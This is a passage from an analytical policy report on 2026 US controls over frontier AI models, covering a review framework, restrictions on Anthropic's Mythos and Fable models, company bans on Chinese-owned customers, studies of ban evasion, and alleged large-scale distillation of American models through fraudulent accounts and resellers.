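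The administration finalised the framework in August. CBS News reported on 10 September that it had not been published, and it was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. One unknown is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That could matter a good deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If the framework prohibits such sharing, an allied government could lose the chance to examine a model that its hospitals and banks will later use.

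Secrecy about the test itself is easier to defend, because a published cyberattack test would help developers train their models to pass it, and attackers might learn from it. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified. But she notes that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She also says that a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. A customer in Munich therefore has no official way to learn whether a model it relies on is under review, or what the review found.

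### Whether the review is voluntary

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this is in effect a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He concedes that no single step created this system, and his argument depends on the order of events. The administration announced a voluntary scheme, shut down Anthropic's models ten days later, and two weeks after that asked OpenAI to limit a launch. OpenAI agreed, knowing that Anthropic's models had just been shut down.

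The administration answers that the scheme is voluntary, as section 3(c) confirms, and that a developer who skips the review breaks no law. Officials also describe the order against Anthropic as an emergency response. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council.

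Conner overstates the conflict in calling the June export controls a stark contradiction of section 3(c). The section limits only what that part of the executive order authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick claimed to be using export law, so his letter did not contradict the order, whatever its other legal defects. But the bar on licensing is then much less reassuring to developers, because the government can comply with it fully and still stop a release by other means.

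Conner has the stronger argument on the practical question, at least for the summer of 2026. OpenAI wanted an open launch, gave it up when the government asked, and went ahead after the government agreed. Kessler's remark in July that companies now knew what tools BIS had makes it hard to believe that such requests carry no threat. But this evidence comes from two companies in a single month, when officials were unusually worried about one technique for getting past a model's safeguards. If a developer declined the review and released a covered model without consequences, that would count heavily against Conner.

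In some respects developers have less protection under this system than they would under a formal licence. De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when they run out. She proposes that the model go on sale by default when the period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence, and that Congress receive a written finding within 48 hours.

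Conner worries more about favouritism. Without public rules, he writes, the administration could in theory approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. He does not accuse the administration of doing this, and he accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

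### What allied organisations could use

Foreign access to Mythos began slowly. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing frustration from foreign diplomats that Glasswing was at first open only to US participants. British organisations may have been an exception, since the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* describes the June expansion as going beyond the United States and the United Kingdom.

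Anthropic declined to name the members that joined in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among their countries and credits an Anthropic blog, but Anthropic's announcement of the expansion names no countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

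Ten days later the Commerce Department's order interrupted this. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, and Techzine reported that at least some Glasswing members could still use the older model. ENISA was not one of them, and it may never have used Mythos, since Techzine says the agency had received an invitation.

The restrictions on Mythos 5 remained in place after 30 June for organisations outside the United States, according to the Slaughter and May interview. On 21 August, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand Glasswing.

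By then Anthropic had found a way to give customers some of the benefit of Mythos 5 without adding them to a list of approved partners. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers could now have the model scan their code through a product called Claude Security. The customer chooses the code, and the product returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. Customers cannot give the model instructions directly, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic offered this to Enterprise customers and did not mention a nationality condition.

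This approach screens by use instead of identity, which may be more useful to a foreign company than a place on a waiting list. It carries some risk because attackers can also use a list of flaws. Anthropic says the product is for scanning code that the customer owns, but anyone can download an open-source program, and the announcement does not explain how Anthropic would distinguish the program's maintainer from an attacker.

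Direct access also became easier in the autumn. On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to security teams that applied through its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access, and began moving Glasswing members into it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the program as available on all paid plans, including those for individuals. By late November vetted organisations could apply for a newer model, Mythos 5.2, at about a third of the original price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes vetting for cyberdefenders and life scientists and does not mention nationality, which suggests that an allied hospital or bank could apply on the same terms as an American one. It does not identify any foreign organisation that has been through the vetting.

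| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and over 40 others | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with the government |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Just over 100 US organisations and agencies | Commerce Department |
| 21 August | Mythos 5, scan results only | Enterprise customers | Anthropic |
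| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security teams that pass vetting | Anthropic, on application |
| Late November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists | Anthropic, on application |

### Reactions abroad and American AI exports

The June shutdown alarmed foreign governments partly because it was so sudden. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Five days after the order, Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that the order was raising doubts among foreign governments about relying on American AI. If the US government decides case by case, foreign customers cannot predict which model they will lose access to next.

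The shutdown is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own trade policy. President Trump's July 2025 order, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), calls for the rest of the world to adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models. Cameron Kerry, now at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that the government "set fire to its own strategy" by ordering Anthropic to deny its best models to every foreigner. Countries that were already uneasy about American technology would now try harder to build or buy their own.

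Kerry bases this partly on experience. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from American internet companies. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which implied that it did apply to everyone else. Kerry recalls that foreign customers began looking for European providers and data centres. The European Union's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States, and a third is under review. An order that barred foreign nationals from an AI model sends allies much the same message.

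This is good evidence that distrust can last for years and make business more expensive. It is weaker evidence about sales, because Kerry gives no figure for what American companies lost after 2013 and no example of a foreign buyer cancelling an AI contract in 2026. He was unlikely to have such an example, because he published his article on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back, and large organisations take months to change suppliers. His count of 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, meaning AI under a country's own control, is closer to a measure of actual spending. But it covers such investment in general as of 2026, and many of those projects must have begun before the shutdown.

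Kerry's own research also complicates his argument. He and colleagues had reported earlier in the year that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone, because each depends on others for part of the supply chain. If so, many angry customers will keep buying American models because nothing else is as good. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's June expansion followed requests from around the world, so foreign organisations responded to their exclusion from Mythos at least partly by asking for access.

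The Brookings argument is therefore convincing about diplomacy, but its claim about sales is unproven. The shutdown made it harder for American officials to promise foreign buyers a reliable supply. Whether those buyers spend less on American AI as a result will depend on how often Washington repeats it and how good the alternatives are, including Chinese models that companies can run on their own computers.

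The risk is already serious enough for individual foreign customers to plan for. Slaughter and May's interview recommends that companies relying on a single US provider for critical operations assess that dependence and prepare a fallback. A second American provider would help if the government acted against one company, as it did in June. If a rule covered every US developer, the customer would need a model from outside the US or one it can run itself, which would probably be somewhat worse.

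A further problem for multinational companies is that an American team may have access to a model that its colleagues abroad are barred from using. The lawyers writing on Mondaq also noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which they presume was an effort to comply with the June order. If Anthropic does collect that data, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users. American customers would then keep their access, and the government would have less reason to hurry a settlement.

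## Company bans on users in China and Chinese-owned firms

American AI companies were refusing users by location long before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to refuse people by citizenship. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all decided not to sell access in China, and this was largely their own choice. BIS's old opinions treat remote use as a service, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States could generally have sold access to a customer in Shanghai without an export licence.

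### Country lists and the July 2024 block

Each company limits its service to certain countries. OpenAI lists only the places where it offers its API, which include Afghanistan but not China, Belarus or Cuba. Anyone who uses the API outside the listed places, or offers it to others there, risks losing their account. A firm in Singapore that builds a translation app on OpenAI's model and sells it in Shanghai therefore breaks the rule, even if none of its staff log in from China.

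The companies infer location from network addresses, phone numbers and payment details. According to *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024), opening a ChatGPT account early on required a network address and a phone number in a permitted country. OpenAI also blocks people who use a payment method from an unsupported country, and Anthropic checks a card's billing address and country of origin against its own list of supported countries. These checks therefore admit a Chinese student in Toronto with a Canadian phone and bank card but exclude a Canadian manager posted to Shanghai.

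Bao and colleagues report that OpenAI tightened its blocking of unsupported countries on 9 July 2024 because it kept detecting API traffic from China. China was already unsupported, so only the enforcement changed. This probably mattered most to software companies, because a start-up that has built a product on the API has to find another model or close the product, while someone who chats with a model can manage without it for a while.

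Chinese users also faced a barrier on their own side, since Beijing had told large technology companies not to offer ChatGPT services.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

A country list does not stop a Chinese company from opening an account through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) that firms from restricted regions were still reaching its models this way. It therefore barred any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership puts it under the control of a place where Claude is unavailable. The ban includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places.

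Anthropic mainly argued that a company under Chinese control may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its managers want and even if it moves its office abroad. Anthropic feared that such companies would use Claude to build applications that ended up serving the Chinese military, or would distil its models to speed up development of their own. It also objected that they could use its models to compete with technology companies from the United States and allied countries, which is at least as much a commercial reason as a security one.

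The argument is much stronger for a subsidiary of a Beijing AI laboratory than for a Chinese-owned furniture maker in Vietnam that wants help with product descriptions. The laboratory can ask for whatever the subsidiary gets from Claude, yet the rule treats both customers alike. A test based on how customers use Claude would distinguish them, but only after the account had been active for some time, and by then the laboratory might already have what it wanted.

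An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the executive also expected to lose some business to competitors. The revenue figure is one person's forecast from the week Anthropic announced the rule. Anthropic's stated security concerns are probably sincere, since it was willing to give up that much revenue.

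In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, said the immediate commercial effect might be modest because US providers already faced barriers there. His view is compatible with the lost sales if most of them were to Chinese-owned firms outside China, which the country list had not excluded. Cook also called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. Semafor described it as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, which overlooks OpenAI's block the year before.

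### What the terms say now

Anthropic enforces its restrictions through its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which make the policy on supported regions binding on business customers and their own users. Customers may not train competing models on Claude or resell it without approval, and they may not give access to anyone whom US law or other applicable international law excludes. Anthropic can suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer has broken these terms.

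OpenAI's published rule is narrower. The warning in its *Supported countries and territories* list for developers covers where people use or offer the service and does not mention who owns the customer. Google also restricts access by country. Bao and colleagues found in 2024 that Gemini was unavailable in China, Iran and Russia. If Cook was right, Google had no public ownership rule in September 2025 either.

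Many businesses get these models from a cloud company instead of from the developer. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry as places to buy Claude, with availability varying by region. The Decoder reports that the ownership rule also covers customers of these services. Country limits already applied on at least Vertex AI, where Anthropic (2024) restricted the use of Claude to countries it supported.

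But the cloud company deals with the customer, and Amazon asks for little information. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, first-time users of Claude on Bedrock usually have to submit a form with their company's name, website and industry, who will use the model and what for. The form does not ask who owns the company, and AWS grants access immediately after it is submitted. A firm that Anthropic's rule excludes could therefore answer every question truthfully and still get access, at least until someone checked its ownership.

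The rules for Microsoft's Azure are less clear. OpenAI's list covers its own API and does not determine what Microsoft may sell to cloud customers under Microsoft's own contracts. A Chinese-owned firm could in principle be allowed to use a model through one company but not the other.

### A Singapore firm and a Chinese engineer

Anthropic's rule would exclude a software firm in Singapore that is 60 per cent owned by a Chinese company, because the Chinese stake is above 50 per cent. The firm would be excluded even if Anthropic supports Singapore, the firm is incorporated there, and its engineers are Singaporeans and Australians.

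If the Chinese company cuts its stake to 45 per cent, the firm falls below the threshold but could still be banned, because Anthropic's underlying test is control and majority ownership is only one example of it. If a Singaporean family owns the other 55 per cent and runs the business, the firm should qualify. If hundreds of small investors own the 55 per cent and the Chinese company picks most of the directors, the firm is probably still under Chinese control. A second Chinese company with a 10 per cent stake would bring the combined Chinese holding back to 55 per cent.

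Indirect ownership is harder to work out. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60 per cent of a Dutch holding company, which owns 80 per cent of the Singapore firm. Multiplying the two shares gives the Shanghai company 48 per cent, just under the threshold. But the Shanghai company controls the Dutch one, which controls the Singapore firm, so it can direct the firm as easily as if it owned 80 per cent itself. Anthropic's statement does not specify how to calculate indirect ownership, but the control test would probably exclude the firm whichever method is used.

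A Chinese engineer at an American-owned firm in Singapore is allowed access, because the rule depends on who owns the employer, not on the nationality of its staff. He would lose access if he worked from Shanghai while visiting his parents.

| User | OpenAI's country list | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore firm, 60% Chinese-owned | Admitted | Refused |
| Singapore firm, 45% Chinese-owned, Chinese owner not in control | Admitted | Admitted |
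| Singapore firm, 45% Chinese-owned, Chinese owner in control | Admitted | Refused |
| Chinese engineer at a US-owned firm in Singapore | Admitted | Admitted |
| The same engineer, working from Shanghai | Refused | Refused |

The June 2026 order did nearly the opposite. It barred the engineer in Singapore but not an American in Texas who works for a Chinese-owned firm.

### Identity checks and their costs

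For ordinary accounts, the companies mostly rely on a network address, a phone number and a payment card. Business customers can expect more questions. Anthropic's terms oblige them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. A copy of its terms for Bedrock contains much the same duty. The terms do not list the documents Anthropic may ask for. To determine who owns a customer, it would presumably need a register of shareholders, and often the names of the people who own or control those shareholders.

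This makes the ownership rule easier to enforce against well-known companies than against obscure ones. Anyone can look up who owns ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba, which the Financial Times named as possibly affected. A small subsidiary with a new name and a Singapore address looks like any other start-up until someone asks for ownership documents. The rule is more useful for closing such a customer's account later than for blocking it at sign-up.

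Checking every customer's owners beforehand would take time. Amazon can grant access to Claude immediately because it only collects customers' answers. If someone had to read company registers in several languages, an honest firm might wait days instead of minutes, and it would also have to give an AI company confidential details about its investors. Amazon asks less of individual developers, accepting a personal portfolio or a GitHub profile in place of a company website.

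Bans can also block permitted users by mistake. OpenAI's *I'm travelling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns that users may lose access when they visit an unsupported country, and that people in supported countries sometimes see the same refusal, including travellers who have already returned home. OpenAI gives no figure for how often it wrongly refuses people.

A business that Anthropic suspends by mistake has limited remedies. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore the service once the problem is fixed, but its terms exclude liability for lost data, lost profits or any other harm from a suspension. The two sides must spend 45 days trying to settle a dispute before either can go to arbitration, and by then a small company that depends on Claude could be in serious trouble. The customer can ask for an injunction sooner.

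A refused customer may also find out little about the reason when one company writes the rule and another applies it. The example here is a single anecdote from *Bedrock Claude model access request failure*, a 2024 thread on Amazon's user forum. Customer support told someone who could not get Claude only that restrictions applied to the account. Another user had suggested that China was the reason.

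### ChatGPT in scientific papers from restricted countries

The best evidence on whether country lists keep people out comes from ChatGPT's first year or so. Bao and colleagues reasoned that if OpenAI's restrictions worked, scientists in China, Russia and Iran would hardly ever use ChatGPT to polish their papers. They collected about 340,000 preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) from servers covering biology, medicine, computing, physics and other fields.

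To detect ChatGPT use, the researchers took abstracts that scientists had written before its release and had ChatGPT polish copies of them. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart, partly by words that early ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". On held-out papers, the classifier was more accurate than two widely used commercial detectors, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. The researchers counted a paper as lacking legal access only if none of its authors worked in a country that OpenAI supported.

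By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access. After adjusting for subject and month, the rate over the whole period to March 2024 was higher for papers from countries without legal access, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points in the other fields. The gap appeared before 31 August 2023, when Baidu opened Ernie Bot, the first major chatbot legal in China, to the general public.

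These results are strong evidence that the country list did not keep out motivated scientists. They do not rule out some effect, because Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere did. Most write in a foreign language and are under pressure to publish in it. If they would have used ChatGPT in 30 per cent of their abstracts without the restriction, a rate of 22 per cent would mean that the restriction prevented about a quarter of the use.

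Bao and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was again 2.2 points higher where OpenAI did not allow it. The comparison helps, but China and South Korea differ in more than their access to ChatGPT, and the result depends heavily on China, which produced over 80 per cent of the papers without legal access.

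The researchers can be nearly certain that any chatbot used was ChatGPT only until early February 2023, when Google and others announced rivals. In those first ten weeks, countries with and without access did not differ significantly, but hardly anybody was using ChatGPT for abstracts yet. The baseline rate in biology and medicine was about 2.6 per cent, barely above the roughly 2 per cent that the classifier had flagged by mistake before ChatGPT existed. In the other fields, the rate was 2.1 points lower for papers from countries without legal access, but most of that gap could be error, because the classifier had already made more false alarms for countries with access. In later months, when there was enough use to measure, some authors may have used another model, although most of the rivals had similar country limits.

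### Italy's ban in 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used daily records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the activity of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain before and after the ban.

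They compared four working days before the ban with four after it:

effect of the ban = (change in Italy) − (change in the other three countries)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything common to all four countries, such as the approach of Easter. On a typical day, about 23 per cent of users produced some output. The ban's estimated effect in Italy was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Among users whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, a proxy for less experience, the chance of producing any output rose by roughly a tenth in the first two days. One explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they were slow to correct.

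The study also measured attempts to get round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks rose by 52 points on an index scaled for each country, and over the week they averaged about 21 points above the expected level. Use of a harder-to-block part of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent. Neither figure measures how many people reached ChatGPT, because somebody who searches for a tool may never install it and people use Tor for many other reasons.

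An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had a much more dramatic result. It followed about 8,000 users and reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent for two working days. That figure covered only finished software releases, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The 2024 paper replaces it, with a larger sample, more countries and broader measures of output, so the 50 per cent figure should no longer be cited as the effect of a ban. The change between versions also suggests that eight days of data can support quite different conclusions.

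Evasion makes all such estimates too small. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers during the Italian ban, explains that people who get round a ban still count as banned in the data. If a fifth of Italian programmers kept using ChatGPT, the average effect would be 80 per cent of the effect on those who lost access. The study therefore looked only at the first week, before many people had found a way round the ban.

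### What this evidence says about today's models

The preprint study and the Italian studies concern people who used an early chatbot for writing or small coding tasks. They do not cover OpenAI's tighter blocking of July 2024 or Anthropic's ownership rule. A classifier trained on words typical of GPT-3.5 would probably miss many texts from a current model. Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding that some programmers did better without ChatGPT is especially dated, since today's coding models are far more capable.

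Since then, the best American models have become much more useful, which gives people a stronger reason to evade a block. Chinese models are also much better, so many users no longer need to. The companies check payment details and can ask businesses to prove who they are, which makes casual evasion harder. More recent evidence comes mainly from the developers. In September 2025, Anthropic complained that Chinese firms were still getting access, which suggests that evasion continued despite the country lists. But Anthropic gave no numbers, and it was justifying a new restriction at the time.

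### Effects on Chinese developers

Beijing was also keeping ChatGPT out of China, so Alibaba and Baidu would have been shielded from much foreign competition even if OpenAI had allowed Chinese users. News reports often credit the company restrictions with helping Chinese AI. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), for example, links the absence of ChatGPT and similar products to the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu. That absence plausibly helped, since companies find customers more easily without foreign competition at home. But OpenAI's tightened block cannot have prompted Baidu to release Ernie Bot, which became available to invited users in March 2023, almost 16 months before the tightening.

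The bans probably affected individual users and companies differently. A scientist who wants to polish an abstract can tolerate an account that stops working now and then, and the preprint study suggests that many did. A company with paying customers cannot build on a service that may suddenly become unavailable, so it has good reason to choose a Chinese model or one it can run itself. This is an inference, because the studies measured individuals, not companies' choices. If it is right, American developers lost their most valuable Chinese customers because of the bans, while many individuals kept using their models.

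A Chinese-owned firm outside China, in Singapore for example, can try OpenAI if it loses access to Claude, because OpenAI's published list has no ownership condition. An Anthropic executive expected some customers to go to competitors. As long as only one American company applies an ownership rule, many of the firms it excludes will probably switch to another American model. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same rule, these firms would have to choose between using a Chinese model, using an open-weight model and hiding their ownership. An ordinary business would probably use one of those models, but a Chinese laboratory that wants to train its own model on Claude's answers has a much stronger reason to hide its ownership.

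## Proxy accounts, resellers and large-scale copying of model outputs

Chinese laboratories want access to American models partly for distillation, which uses one model's answers to train another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers object when a competitor distills their models, and their terms restrict it. During 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude, mostly through fraudulent accounts. Much of the traffic came through resellers whose other customers are ordinary programmers, students and academics.

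### How distillation works over an API

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large set of prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model, called the student, to respond to the same prompts in a similar way. This saves money, since the developer might otherwise have to pay an expert for a good solution to a hard programming problem. The answers are more useful if they include the reasoning that the stronger model, called the teacher, produced before answering, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or write new training problems.

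Copying a narrow skill from a model may take little data. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. One person could collect 5,000 answers in a month at about 170 a day, which might not look unusual.

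Copying a broad range of abilities can take millions of exchanges, which gives a provider something to detect, though not necessarily in any one account. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, relays Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

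A programmer could easily send that many in a morning. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 Alibaba accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a pace nobody could keep up by hand.

Providers therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of prompting Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set.

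### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026, attributing more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It did not say how many accounts each company had used, except that Moonshot had used hundreds. Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic published figures for five companies.

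| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Period not given |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Period not given |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Period not given |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
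| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added together. DeepSeek also looks smaller than Moonshot over the summer because the figures cover different periods, but its daily rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's average.

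Anthropic used network addresses, shared infrastructure and data attached to the requests to identify the companies behind the February campaigns. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

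These grounds are fairly specific, but they depend on logs that outsiders cannot inspect. The counts also depend on separating mixed traffic. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and resellers deliberately mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A sorting error could attribute millions of exchanges to the wrong company.

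TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly by the time it published. China's commerce ministry has since called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

Anthropic's September report claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. In one of them, a user who Anthropic believed was probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked whether a man under camera surveillance was behaving abnormally. If the report is right, this user got Claude's help unknowingly and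 without a Claude account, despite an ownership rule meant partly to keep Claude from the Chinese military.

### Other accusers and independent evidence

According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. Uren writes that in February 2026, Google and OpenAI joined Anthropic in saying that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns.

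The US government backed them on 8 September with a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

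The advisory supports the developers' general claim, but parts of it are careless. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 using American models, including GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period had ended. DeepSeek may have used it for later updates, since it kept revising V3, but GPT-5 cannot have helped create the R1 that surprised the industry in January 2025.

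The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on public sale for only three days in June and again from 1 July, and K3 was in the news by 17 July. Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in under three weeks, but would have had to add that data very late in training. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's campaign mostly targeted Opus models, and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's.

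The best independent evidence comes from Reuters, whose reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. For example, Alibaba researchers described in April 2025 how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The documents confirm that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, sometimes openly, but they do not confirm the use of fraudulent accounts or the millions of exchanges, for which American developers and the US government remain the main sources.

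### The resale market

Qian (2026), writing for ChinaTalk, found that university professors, students, hobbyists and tech workers buy American AI from Chinese resellers. Most customers are not trying to copy a model. They can pay in yuan through the usual Chinese payment apps. They send their requests to the reseller, known in Chinese as a "transfer station", which forwards the requests from accounts it controls. For requests to Claude, Anthropic sees only the reseller's account.

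Resellers typically charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official rate. One yuan, worth about a seventh of a dollar, often buys tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Resellers manage this partly by sharing flat-rate subscriptions among many customers and partly by fraud, including the use of stolen payment cards. Nobody has a reliable figure for the market's size, but Anthropic reported in February that a single network was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

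The customers' conversations are also valuable, because a log of a programmer working with Claude contains real problems, the model's attempts and often a sign of which attempt worked. In May Qian could not verify claims that resellers were systematically selling such logs, but Anthropic said in its September report that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors. It also said that MiniMax had set up its own resale service through a shell company. That service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which is odd because MiniMax has its own models to sell.

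If laboratories can buy conversation logs, blocking their accounts will not be enough to stop them from copying model outputs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that some of the purchased conversations came from legitimate accounts; a provider examining one of these would find a real person asking real questions.

### Whether resellers supply the advertised model

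Buyers who use resellers cannot easily tell which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 resellers, which it calls shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some official APIs are unavailable.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models from each of three popular services. They tested only these three in depth, although Qian's article says they audited all 17. Their fingerprinting tool sent each model a fixed set of questions and measured how closely its answers resembled those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8 per cent), the closest match was not the advertised model.

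The researchers tested the tool on six of their own services, where they knew which model was running. It raised a false alarm 3 per cent of the time and missed a substitution 5 per cent of the time. At that false-alarm rate, 24 services with no substitutions would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 mismatches should be real.

Some of them are not obviously cheating, though. In four, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and in a fifth it was a different version of the same DeepSeek model. The other six looked like a weaker or cheaper model. For example, one service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

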